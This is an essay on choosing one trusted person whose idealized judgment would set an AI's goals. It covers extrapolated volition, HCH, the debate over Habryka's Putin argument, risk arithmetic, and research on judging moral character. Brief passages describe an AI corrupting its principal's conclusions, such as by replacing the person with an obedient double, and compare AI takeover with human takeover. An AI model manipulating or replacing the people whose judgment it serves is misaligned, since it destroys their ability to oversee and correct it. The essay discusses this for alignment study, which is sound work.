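# Choosing and verifying one person whose idealized judgment would be trusted

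## What would one person be trusted to do?

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the name. Its supporters describe a procedure for finding out what is good and make the outcome the system's goal, instead of listing what is good themselves. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Indirect normativity*, gives the example of whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

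Relying on a person's idealized judgment makes sense because any list of values written today could be wrong. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had had to program a superintelligence. Programming in their own values would have led to a future full of glorious deaths in battle. If they had noticed that people sometimes change their minds, they could instead have asked for whatever they would want after learning and thinking a great deal more.

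Idealizing a judgment means working out what someone would judge with more knowledge, more time and better reasoning. The procedure could start from everyone's judgment or from that of one trusted person, whose idealized judgment would then set the standard for what to do. Most people who take the single-person version seriously want the trusted person to be an altruist, someone who gives weight to other people's good for its own sake and not as a means to personal ends.

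### Extrapolated volition

Suppose a friend asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but you do find lemonade. You think your friend would want the lemonade if they knew what you now know about the refrigerator, so you bring it. In this example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, you take your model of your friend's mind, improve its information, and act on what the improved model would choose.

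Yudkowsky's extrapolation also has a person consider more arguments and gain self-knowledge, along with some self-control. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might drop the cause after seeing a printout of the bitterness behind it. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want after being idealized in all these ways.

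*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes a person's volition from their decision. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his decision is A and his volition is B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve on the ground that Steve hurts people. His actual motive is hatred, yet he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. The present Fred would readily agree with a volition at short distance, but he would find one at long distance incomprehensible and so could not vouch for it as his own.

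Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the version for many people, and consists of the parts of their extrapolated volitions that agree. For example, nearly everyone, after idealization, might want not to be turned into paperclips, so an AI guided by CEV would prevent that. It would leave people to choose their own pizza toppings, since they might never agree on those. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them. In the 2004 account, a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity can offset a weak and muddled one among 60%. People also use the term loosely. Some forum writers speak of one person's CEV, and Yudkowsky once explained the word "coherent" using the example of an AI run on a single extrapolated human.

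### Humans Consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a more mechanical definition of a person's enlightened judgment in January 2016. In his setup, a human called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

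His earlier version of the idea, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, includes the question of how long a flight will take. Hugh sees that the answer depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination, and he puts each part to the machine. Suppose the route takes seven hours in still air. One copy of Hugh studies the winds and answers that they will add forty minutes. Another estimates a twenty-minute wait above the airport. A third asks further copies about each crew member, then answers that there is no reason to expect delay. The first Hugh adds these up and answers eight hours. Each copy does only a modest amount of work, and the splitting stops at questions a copy can answer unaided.

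Christiano put the forerunner in mathematical terms. Let J be a function that returns an answer to any question. Let R(J) stand for the answers that a person would write down after a few days' work on each question, with J available to consult. J reflects the person's considered judgment when

J = R(J),

that is, when another round of reflection leaves every answer where it was. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, if J may answer at random. It does not guarantee a good one. Christiano's own worry is an answer V that works like a virus, so that anyone who reads V replies with V to whatever question is on the table. That too satisfies the equation. He thinks it unlikely, because a person with unlimited copies can check every step in enormous detail.

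Choosing a different person changes R, and therefore J. Christiano acknowledges that the result depends on the person and their surroundings, but holds both fixed to keep the mathematics simple. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be hardly better than the child's first reaction, because a four-year-old does not know to ask "How should I approach this question?" Christiano thinks there is a good chance that a capable adult is past the threshold where asking such questions is enough to keep improving the reasoning.

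That threshold concerns competence. Nothing in the equation makes a capable but selfish person kinder, since every copy has the same motives as the original. Christiano hopes that versions of HCH that engineers could build would match the human's enlightened judgment, "at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise". A more guarded human makes the system less capable, and he leaves open whether a system based on a prudent human can be both safe and powerful. But a careful, wise egoist would also meet his condition as worded, and HCH would then faithfully report the egoist's judgment, which would be a problem for everyone else.

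An altruistic Hugh might not answer the question he is asked. The alignment researcher Joe Collman has argued that in a related scheme, where AI systems debate before a human judge, a judge who wants the best for the world has reason to reward the most valuable information on offer, whether or not it answers the question. By the same reasoning, Hugh might respond to a question about a flight with a cure for a cancer.

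### Christiano's 2012 formalization

In a predecessor to HCH, the person's judgment directly becomes the AI's goal. The core idea, described in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, is that the utility of a possible world is how good the person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely enough to write it as code.

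The plan begins with data from a scan of someone's brain and a search for the model that best explains the data. That model is the hypothetical person, who is placed in an imaginary setting with unlimited computing power and can deliberate for as long as it takes. Christiano replied to readers in the comments on *formalizing value extrapolation* that he expected the person to begin by building pleasant surroundings and some company, perhaps copies of themselves or people reconstructed from simulated Earths. At the end the process outputs a number, and the AI acts to make that number high. The AI never has to run the process, only to reason about what it would output, much as an engineer can know things about a program without running it.

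Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, a standard he called the "not terrible" bar. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

One reader compared the setup to kidnapping, because a person shut up for life with a single moral question might grow resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the comforts of the setting would prevent much of this, but he granted that the person's values could change in other ways. The person would realize that the situation was hypothetical when they found infinitely powerful computers at hand, and Christiano expected that in that position his own view of how much hypothetical people matter would shift. Another reader thought it would be far too hard for one person to found a whole society of simulated minds and keep everyone in it, including the founder,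 from value drift, a change in what someone cares about that they would have rejected beforehand.

A more technical objection concerned what the AI could learn from the definition. If the scan data were replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled fingerprint of the data, the definition would still mathematically pick out the same person. But an AI that could not unscramble the hash could not work out from the definition alone that this person would object to torture.

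Christiano's later thinking goes some way to meet these complaints. He came to doubt that an AI able to acquire power would also be able to reason about so abstract a definition, and he worried that hypothetical people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions. He now prefers real people who deliberate in the real world while their AI keeps them safe and preserves their options, and who then tell it what they want. This creates a new danger, because an AI whose goal is "whatever they conclude" gains by corrupting the conclusion. His tentative remedy multiplies scores together. For each short stretch of time, say an hour, the person looks at who they have become and estimates what fraction of their values the change has cost. With losses l₁, l₂ and so on, and V for the final verdict on how well things went,

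utility = (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × V.

If the AI replaces the person with an obedient double, one of the losses is 100% and the product is zero, however enthusiastic the double's verdict is. If the scores were added instead, later gains could make up for the murder. Small losses also compound, so a hundred steps that each lose 1% leave about 37%. Christiano expects most hourly losses to be exceptionally small, and he says the method has many problems.

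### Why one altruist might be enough

A person's extrapolated volition includes everything they care about, including their moral concerns. A thorough altruist cares about everyone's good, so their extrapolated volition already includes it. The idealized altruist will also discover whether it is right to give everybody a say, and will arrange it only if it is. One contributor to the forum LessWrong even suggested that a totally altruistic person's extrapolated volition might be the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humanity.

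A more practical variant on the same forum would extrapolate the volition of only the team that builds the AI. Its proponent expected the result to respect everyone, and thought that starting from a few people, or even one, would be much safer than starting from billions with conflicting wishes. Another contributor, who also favoured a small group, pointed out that this was inconsistent, because starting from the team could be safer only if its volition differed from humanity's.

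On Arbital, Yudkowsky states the case for extrapolating only the contributors' volitions and replies to it. His reply is more about fairness than outcomes. He argues that Alice cannot expect Carol to accept Alice's volition as the standard unless Carol believes Alice's will agree with her own more than Bob's would. At that point, he says, they may as well extrapolate everybody. In 2004 he wrote more bluntly that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

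*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for basing CEV on a distinguished minority rather than all of humanity, but it rejects relying on a single person, because any one individual might be a psychopath and greater knowledge might not make their humane side prevail. A larger group dilutes that risk. The objection is strong against picking someone blindly but weaker against picking someone whose character others have established. A group also offers little protection when its members share a flaw, and the essay concedes that a small group could fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

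The argument for one altruist seems to hold, but it depends heavily on what "altruist" means. An altruist can care about people's good without deferring to their view of it. Under CEV, a minority that wants animals protected has to use up some of its influence to get its way. An altruist in sole charge of the standard could protect animals without giving up any influence, and people who disagreed would have their interests counted but no say in the decision. How much this matters depends on whether the idealized judgments of different decent people would agree, which alignment writers were still disputing in 2026.

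### A ruler and a model

None of these proposals requires the trusted person to govern, so they would not have to give orders or appoint people. In the 2012 plan, the person could be represented by a scan and a calculation. The living original might go home afterwards and hold no power. Bribing or threatening them then could not change the answer, because later events in their life, such as growing rich or falling ill, would not enter the definition.

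This removes some of the dangers of dictatorship but not others. The modelled person may well work out that their verdict will settle everything, and would then be reasoning with absolute power, in private and for a very long time. Christiano's later version is closer to ordinary rule because its people are alive and command an AI that protects them and gathers resources for them. One person could also have a much smaller role, such as the Last Judge, who would only approve or veto a finished result.

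For the larger role, a candidate would have to meet four conditions.

1. The person's motives are altruistic now, beneath the reputation and the good works.
2. The motives survive power. Yudkowsky's fallback for CEV contains a usable test: it discards any part of a volition that, given unchecked power, would not care about other people's welfare or bother to work out what they want.
3. The motives survive idealization, so that centuries of thought and a much larger stock of arguments do not turn concern for others into something else.
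4. Other people can check the evidence for all of this. The candidate's own conviction is not enough, and neither is the word of whoever did the choosing.

The conditions on power and idealization apply to circumstances no candidate has ever been in. Whoever verifies the choice has to infer whether a candidate would meet those conditions from how the candidate has behaved with ordinary temptations and amounts of reflection, and from what is known about how other people changed.

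## How much would it matter who was chosen?

Checking the four conditions would be wasted effort if nearly everyone's idealized judgment turned out well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, came close to arguing this in April 2026, using a hard case. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026), he imagines Russia's president with everything he wants, no need to hold on to power, and the means to make himself wiser and learn any fact. Habryka thinks that what this Putin did with the world would probably be fairly good, whereas many people in AI debates assume it would be terrible.

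### Habryka's case for Putin

Habryka thinks rulers are cruel mostly because of what they must do to stay in power. He draws on the popular book *The Dictator's Handbook*. A leader who depends on a small circle of backers has to pay off cronies, crush rivals and keep the public down, whatever he would prefer. Putin probably doesn't enjoy faking elections or getting rid of generals who plot against him. He probably does enjoy admiration, but people can admire him without suffering. Without the threat of a coup, most of his reasons for cruelty would disappear. One commenter doubted this, since Stalin and the Kim dynasty became more brutal as the checks on them fell away.

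Habryka also argues that the climb to the top selects mainly for competence and only a little for malice. He puts Putin at roughly the 90th percentile of evil, which is still within the ordinary human range. He adds that people overestimate how wicked foreign leaders are and tend to assume that someone who is evil in one way is evil in every way. Another commenter replied that competence and malice are hard to separate in politics because people reach the top by being good at stopping rivals from cooperating, as Stalin did when his paranoia prevented a palace coup.

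The hopeful part of the case rests on ordinary attachments. Putin has friends, and almost certainly people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans share. Habryka's best guess is that the vast majority of people, if their values were extrapolated from such beginnings, would want a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognizably human ways. He expects that most animals and AI systems would end up with very different values as they got smarter, and allows that humans may diverge from each other too.

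The person chosen might still cause vast suffering as a by-product, as factory farming does. Habryka answers that the ideal cow for meat production would not be sentient, just fat and muscle cells growing on their own. He expects a mind built purely to admire a ruler to be similarly simple, without much capacity to suffer. If some suffering remained, he thinks even a minuscule amount of concern would be enough to eliminate it.

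A commenter pointed out that Habryka applies this reasoning to suffering but not to happiness. If a wish for submissive people produces hollow minds that cannot really suffer, a wish for happy people might produce hollow minds that cannot really flourish. Habryka's argument works only if the dictator cares about the full depth of other people's happiness but not of their submission. Perhaps love for a friend does involve the whole person in a way that enjoying applause does not. But that needs an argument, and without one, his reasoning makes heaven less likely as well as hell.

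### Compared with what?

Habryka compares Putin with an empty future, or with one shaped by the extrapolated values of a random non-human mammal or of a current chatbot without human supervision. He would still prefer his own values to Putin's. He is arguing against the view that America should race to build AI before China does, even if slowing down would be safer. He thinks it is much better for someone to win than for no one to, though he doesn't want to reward whoever races fastest.

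Some AI researchers doubt that the inhuman alternative is so bad. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called the choice between the CEV of a median human and that of Claude 3 Opus, a model made by his employer Anthropic, "a pretty close call", though he would probably pick Claude. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. He notes that current models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people, but that heavier training for economic work could make their successors less nice. A counterargument in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's piece is that human values may vary within a fairly narrow range, whereas nobody knows much about what future AI systems will value. An AI could therefore be better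 on average and still be the riskier choice.

Neither comparison quite fits the deliberate choice of a trusted person. Habryka is asking about a last resort, where the alternative to Putin is nothing of value. People choosing deliberately can pick someone else, consult many people, or wait. Even if Habryka is right about Putin, the choice could still matter enormously, because a fairly good future might hold only a small fraction of the value of a very good one.

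### Cruelty that survives reflection

The most contested question in the replies was whether anyone who had thought it through would want other people to suffer. Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong commenter, thinks that plenty of people enjoy lording power over others, and that some of them do it because they want their victims to suffer. He would prefer extinction to Putin having a superintelligence. He also raises the case of a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. If the zealot wants this only because God does, learning that there is no God would end the wish. But the wish may have become part of the zealot's idea of a just world, in which case it would remain.

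Habryka replies that almost everyone wants true beliefs, and that few people in power would keep a doctrine after learning everything there is to know. He also doubts that a tyrant's desire to terrorize people would grow with his resources. A tyrant might want to bully a court, but probably not a whole galaxy. For these reasons, Habryka says he is more than 90% confident in Putin's case.

Habryka illustrates his argument about scale with someone who hates Bob. This person could keep Bob on Earth and torture him forever, and could do the same to thousands of other enemies. Habryka grants that this is bad, but thinks the good done elsewhere would probably outweigh it. For the harm to be greater, this person would have to keep creating new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob. That would require unusual views about decision theory and about whether hurting a copy hurts Bob.

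A commenter thought this made hatred too intellectual. They argued that an obsessive hater never feels Bob is suffering enough, and once Bob's pain is at its maximum, the only way to add to it is to make more copies of Bob. Habryka sees this as a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse on reflection. The commenter answered that a strong enough urge could steer the reflection itself. The hater would correctly see that giving up the hatred would spare Bob, and so would protect the hatred.

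Habryka concedes that his argument about scale doesn't cover sadists who enjoy suffering in general, because they might want endless new varieties of cruelty, as other people do of art. He thinks such people are extremely rare and gives Putin about a 3% chance of being one. He says most reports of them trace back to propaganda. Another commenter cites prosecutions of people who torment children online and tell each other how much they enjoy it.

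David Althaus, who writes about long-term risks from human malevolence, argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that the values of both sadists and ideological fanatics might survive idealization. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, he suggests that some fanatics would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil and would use AI to make reality match them. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. A comment on that essay contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to torture anyone forever and would in principle be open to reflection.

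Habryka objects that the fanaticism essay describes people who are incapable of doubt and then counts hundreds of millions of ordinary believers among them. He thinks most people who behave fanatically become more moderate once those around them stop. He is probably right that the essay counts too many people as fanatics, but his point about the influence of other people is less reassuring when only one person is trusted. In Christiano's 2012 plan, the hypothetical person creates their own companions, so a zealot could create only people who never push back.

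In May 2026, a commenter on LessWrong rejected Habryka's premise that such people are rare. The commenter guessed that between 5% and 50% of people value the suffering of others for its own sake and would still do so if they had godlike knowledge and security. They expected these people to be over-represented at the top, because people on the way up repeatedly have to choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity.

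The same reply argued that the result could depend on the order of the improvements. If Hitler gained perfect knowledge of economics and sociology first, he might discover that he had blamed Jews for things with other causes, and drop his antisemitism. If he gained perfect self-control first, he might realize that learning could change his values, and lock in his Nazi ideals before that happened. Several people answered that such a lock-in would be a botched idealization, or a foolish move for anyone with a superintelligent adviser. One of them thought that fewer than 5% of people would want large-scale suffering after reflection, even if many would want revenge on particular enemies.

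### Indifference that wastes the future

A ruler need not be malicious to cause a bad outcome. Ruthenis suggests that a selfish ruler might never build the great civilization on which Habryka's argument relies. He could instead hoard the available resources to prolong his own life and keep a small circle of people who live and die at his whim. The suffering would then be about as large as the flourishing, with no large, happy population to outweigh it. Habryka answers that most people want children and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

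Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thinks Putin might never do the reflecting, because people dislike changing their minds and may ignore an AI that tells them their convictions are wrong. Habryka finds this hard to imagine over centuries, since Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have to make an effort to stay the same. But as someone replied, a person can become much smarter without re-examining their values. A procedure that does the idealizing for the person would remove part of this problem, but it could not interest them in a moral question they had never found interesting.

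Indifference can also do active harm. Suppose the trusted person loves wild landscapes and doesn't care about animal pain. They might preserve nature, with its starvation and disease, on a cosmic scale forever. Habryka's point about the ideal cow doesn't help here, because this person wants real animals in real forests and would reject an optimized substitute.

### Sincere moral error

An altruist is unlikely to torture Bob or waste the future through selfishness, but could still be badly wrong about what is good. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals to give advanced AI, says in a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good* that people who were genuinely trying to do good, and who largely achieved their aims, have caused many horrific things.

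The May 2026 reply suggested that one person with unlimited power might decide that death gives life its meaning and make everyone mortal, while another might conclude that life is suffering and end it. A commenter on Habryka's post believes that Yudkowsky now expects some people's extrapolated volition to be an empty universe, because they hate suffering so much more than they like flourishing. Someone like that could be much kinder than average and pass any test of altruism.

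Whether this is an error depends on who is judging. One commenter would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person suffers the longest torture physically possible. Habryka finds such views strange, and gives the example of a life that is almost entirely wonderful but includes a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, which most people would presumably accept. Another commenter, who also puts preventing torture first, replied that the example assumes that endless torture is just many short tortures added together, and that good and bad can be summed across times and people. So two sincere altruists could think for a very long time and still disagree about whether the universe should contain anyone.

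Another commenter would rather take a chance on someone psychologically typical, with no severe trauma or involvement in extreme forms of spirituality, than on someone whose present words and actions are especially good. The commenter's doubtful cases include a Buddhist monk or nun who has lived a life of extreme asceticism. If this is right, a search for the most outstanding altruist might find the kind of unusual mind whose extrapolation is hardest to predict. This is only one person's hunch, but it is a reason to look for psychological soundness as well as generosity.

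### The break-even chance

How sure anyone needs to be about a candidate depends on how bad the bad outcomes are. Let a good outcome be worth 1 and an empty future 0. Suppose a bad person would produce something *k* times as bad as the good outcome is good, so that it is worth −*k*. If the chance of having picked a bad person is *p*, the choice beats an empty future when

(1 − p) − k × p > 0, which means p < 1 / (k + 1).

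| How many times as bad as the good outcome is good (k) | Break-even chance of a bad person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 32 | 1 in 33 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |

If a good person would do as much good as a bad person would do harm, a 50% chance of choosing a good person is enough to break even. If the harm would be 100 times as large as the good, a 1% chance of choosing a bad person is slightly too high.

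The ratio of 100 comes from a note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 to illustrate a point of Cederborg's. One proposal for settling disagreements within coherent extrapolated volition gives everyone a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain as if the vote would be decided by a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a case where a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else punished as heretics, as severely as possible. The other delegates fear even a small chance of this, so they agree to vote for a lesser punishment. That punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

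Yudkowsky supposes that 1% of people want hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would give up the whole future to avoid it. In the parliament the lottery is only a threat and is never held, but picking one trusted person at random would mean holding it.

No one has measured the true ratio. A high ratio fits the common feeling that the worst pain is much worse than the best pleasure is good. One reader of Cederborg's argument suggested that evolution produced this lopsidedness and that minds designed for happiness need not share it, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. The commenter who would reject paradise for the sake of one tortured person would find no finite ratio high enough and no chance of a bad choice acceptable.

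Habryka's own estimate was a 3% chance that Putin enjoys cruelty. If that meant a 3% chance of the bad outcome, choosing Putin would be worth 0.94 at a ratio of 1 and −2.03 at a ratio of 100, and would stop being better than nothing at a ratio of about 32. For people in general, the May 2026 reply's guess of 5% to 50% is far too high to pass the 100-to-1 test. A more hopeful participant's guess, that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, falls almost exactly at the break-even point. All of these figures are guesses by people on a forum.

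Suppose a cruel outcome would be 100 times as bad as the good outcome would be good. If half of all otherwise harmless candidates would leave the universe nearly empty, the break-even chance of choosing a cruel person falls by half, to about 1 in 200. It falls by the same amount if every harmless candidate would be productive but waiting, or consulting more people, would secure half the value of the good outcome.

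Cederborg's remedy for the parliament would instead limit the size of the harm. The AI would count a preference about a given person, Steve, only if it amounted to concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. A designer could apply the same filter to one trusted person's preferences, which would rule out the revenge on Bob. Cederborg's version of the rule protects the people whose volitions the AI consults, so it would have to be extended to everyone else, including minds that don't exist yet and so can't approve of anything.

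Breaking even is also a low standard, because it only makes the choice as good as an empty universe. Suppose we want to keep 90% of the value of a guaranteed good outcome. If a bad outcome is as bad as a good one is good, the chance of choosing a bad person can be at most 5%, and a random stranger would already meet that standard at the low end of the May 2026 guess. If a bad outcome is 100 times as bad, the chance can be at most about 1 in 1,010. Starting from 5%, the evidence about a candidate would then have to be around 53 times as likely to come from a good person as from a bad one.

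## How accurately can a person's moral character be judged?

Evidence that is 53 times as likely to come from a good person as from a bad one would be hard to get from any assessment of character. Psychologists have studied the accuracy of such assessments for about a hundred years. Most of their subjects were volunteers who gained little by seeming better than they were, whereas a candidate for the trusted role would gain a great deal. The results are therefore close to a best case.

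### Is there a stable character to find?

In the 1920s most American educators thought a teacher could make a child honest, and that the child would then be honest everywhere. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and the psychologist Mark May spent five years testing that idea. According to Fairchild's (2006) doctoral thesis on their work, they started with deceit because it mattered in everyday life and they could measure it precisely. They also studied what they called service, by comparing the work children did for themselves with the work they did for others, and self-control, by tempting children away from an approved task.

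The deceit tests gave thousands of children a chance to cheat that looked safe. In one, the researchers secretly copied the children's answers, handed the papers back for the children to mark, and then checked who had changed an answer. In others, children could peek during a puzzle that required closed eyes, exaggerate their results in an athletics contest, or keep some coins. A child who cheated in one setting was only a little more likely to cheat in another. The average correlation between two honesty tests was about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. May argued that habits are specific and carry over only between situations that have something in common.

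This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a person to trust. If honesty on a school test is such a poor guide to honesty in a game, then kindness to colleagues may be a poor guide to what someone would want for everyone on Earth.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used findings like these to build a general argument known as situationism. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, argues that differences in behaviour are due more to circumstances than to differences between people. In one experiment he cites, a stranger dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 callers who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Doris thinks people have only "local" traits, so the same person might reliably help after finding a dime and reliably walk past without one. He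 also thinks one person can have both honest and dishonest dispositions.

Doris also draws on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Milgram gave other people a clear description of the situation and asked them how they would behave. On average they thought they would stop at about 150 volts, and none expected to go past 300. They thought that at most 1% or 2% of other people would reach the maximum of 450 volts. In the experiment, 65% did, so people with an ordinary knowledge of human nature had made a forecast more than thirty times too low.

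Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The phone booth study had only 41 subjects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reports problems replicating it, although many other studies have found that people's moods affect how much they help. Laboratory studies of bystanders may also mislead. In one, 70% of people who were alone went to help a woman they heard fall in the next room, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. But in 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression from three countries, at least one bystander intervened 91% of the time. On average, 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened, so most bystanders still did nothing.

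The psychologist Seymour Epstein made a more useful reply in 1979. One act is a bad sample of a person, as one exam question is a bad sample of what a student knows, but much of the error cancels out in an average. Epstein had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's record was a poor predictor of another day's, whereas the average of many days was a good predictor of the average of many others. If single acts correlate with each other at r, then two averages of k acts each should correlate at

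k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With Hartshorne and May's 0.23, this gives 0.75 for ten acts and 0.86 for twenty. Their own data fit the pattern. J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues pointed out in 1983 that one of the inquiry's tests of helpfulness correlated only about 0.20 with another, but five such tests combined correlated 0.61 with the child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

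In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson showed how both sides could be right. He asked people to report several times a day, for two or three weeks, how sociable, hard-working or warm they were being. A typical person went through nearly the whole range, but each person's average hardly changed. Fleeson defines a trait as a spread of behaviour with a stable centre. The philosopher Christian Miller thinks that in moral matters this centre usually lies between virtue and vice, and that most people have "mixed" traits, which hold across many situations and combine good dispositions with bad ones.

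Defenders of virtue often add that real virtue is rare, as Aristotle thought. Doris accepts that the experiments can't rule out a small percentage of truly virtuous people, but he doubts that an ideal so few can reach is much use as a guide to living. Choosing a trusted person requires only one altruist, so it doesn't matter if most people would fall short. But rare traits are hard to identify reliably, as the arithmetic of selection will show.

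How reassuring the averages are depends on the job. HCH depends mostly on the person's usual behaviour, because it combines so many small judgments. A Last Judge makes a single decision, and someone with an excellent average could still get that decision wrong.

### How well do other people see it?

Harman went further than Doris and argued that ordinary judgments of character have no justification, because people constantly explain behaviour by character when circumstances explain it better. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that there are good reasons to doubt that this error, though found in laboratories, pervades everyday judgments.

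One way to test how accurately people judge moral character is to see whether those who know the same person agree. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues studied 173 students and local residents. Participants rated themselves on 41 statements about their fairness, honesty, compassion, self-restraint and general morality, and 493 of their friends, relatives and colleagues rated them on the same statements. A person's own rating correlated 0.36 with that of a single acquaintance, and two acquaintances' ratings of the same person correlated 0.24. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that two acquaintances would agree on whether someone's character is better or worse than average about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

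The results for individual traits are worse for this purpose than the overall result. Compassion, the trait on the list closest to altruism, had the lowest agreement between people and their acquaintances, at 0.15. Acquaintances agreed least with each other about honesty, at 0.09, and most about self-restraint, at 0.35, probably because it is easy to notice who overindulges. Across the 41 statements, agreement tended to be higher for traits that show in behaviour and lower for traits that everyone wants to have. A trusted person's concern for others is inward and highly desirable, so agreement about it would tend to be low.

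Agreement might also come from something other than character, such as acquaintances liking the person and rating them generously, but allowing for how much they liked the person made almost no difference. Helzer and colleagues also think it unlikely that acquaintances were repeating what the person had said about themselves, because people would boast most about the most desirable traits, and agreement was lowest on those. Both answers are reasonable for a study of volunteers, but the volunteers nominated their own acquaintances. Anyone vetting a candidate would have to find former employees and estranged friends independently.

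There are two reasons to expect better results in practice. First, local residents' acquaintances agreed far more than students' acquaintances did (0.36 against 0.08). The groups were small, but adults may have a more settled character than students, or friends who have seen more of it. Second, asking more people helps for the same reason that adding up more acts does. By the formula above, if the correlation between any two acquaintances is 0.24, the average rating from 29 of them would correlate 0.9 with the average from 29 others. For honesty, where the correlation is 0.09, reaching the same level would take 91 acquaintances. Few people have that many who know them well enough to judge, though someone with a long public career might.

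This only removes mistakes that differ from one acquaintance to the next. If everyone has seen the same pleasant manner and nobody has seen what lies behind it, interviewing a hundred of them will produce consistent but wrong answers. Errors may also depend on the kind of person making the judgment. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* describes a study in which pairs of people who knew each other well judged each other's honesty, humility and proneness to guilt with reasonable accuracy, but also tended to assume that the other person's morals were like their own. A kind referee will therefore tend to see kindness, and a candidate surrounded by kind people may get better references than they deserve.

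PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions* describes a newer attempt to separate these sources of error. Victoria Pringle and colleagues divided impressions of character into the part on which people and their acquaintances agree, the part only the person sees, and the part only others see. Their first study involved 266 students. The division would help a selection panel, because a large gap between someone's self-image and reputation is worth investigating, whichever is more flattering.

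### Good friends and good judges

Friends and colleagues may also judge character by a different standard from the one that matters here. Helzer and Critcher, in *What Do We Evaluate When We Evaluate Moral Character?*, argue that people judge character to decide whether someone is worth a long-term relationship. In one of their studies, 186 students rated 40 good qualities a friend might have, both for how moral each was and for how unwilling they would be to have a relationship with someone who lacked it. The two ratings correlated at 0.87 across the qualities. If they are right, a glowing reference mostly means that someone is loyal, fair and dependable toward people they know, and plenty of such people care very little about strangers.

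Measuring a person's overall goodness is harder than measuring a list of traits agreed on beforehand, as Helzer and colleagues did. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) imagine a "moralometer" that could rank any two people, and conclude that anyone is unlikely to build one that would satisfy most theorists. If judges use their own standards, the score depends on the judge. For example, Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, apparently thought highly of his fellow Nazis' moral character. If researchers set the standards, they have to defend a moral theory, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

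Even someone with the right list of virtues would have to weigh them against each other. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask who is better: Justin, who regularly helps others for selfish reasons, or Ryan, whose motives are pure but who rarely follows through. Ryan looks much more promising as the trusted person, though most employers would want Justin. Idealization starts from what a person cares about, and a powerful AI would supply the follow-through. Justin helps for the sake of rewards that may disappear once he has everything he wants. Most tests of character rely on behaviour, so Justin would tend to score higher on them.

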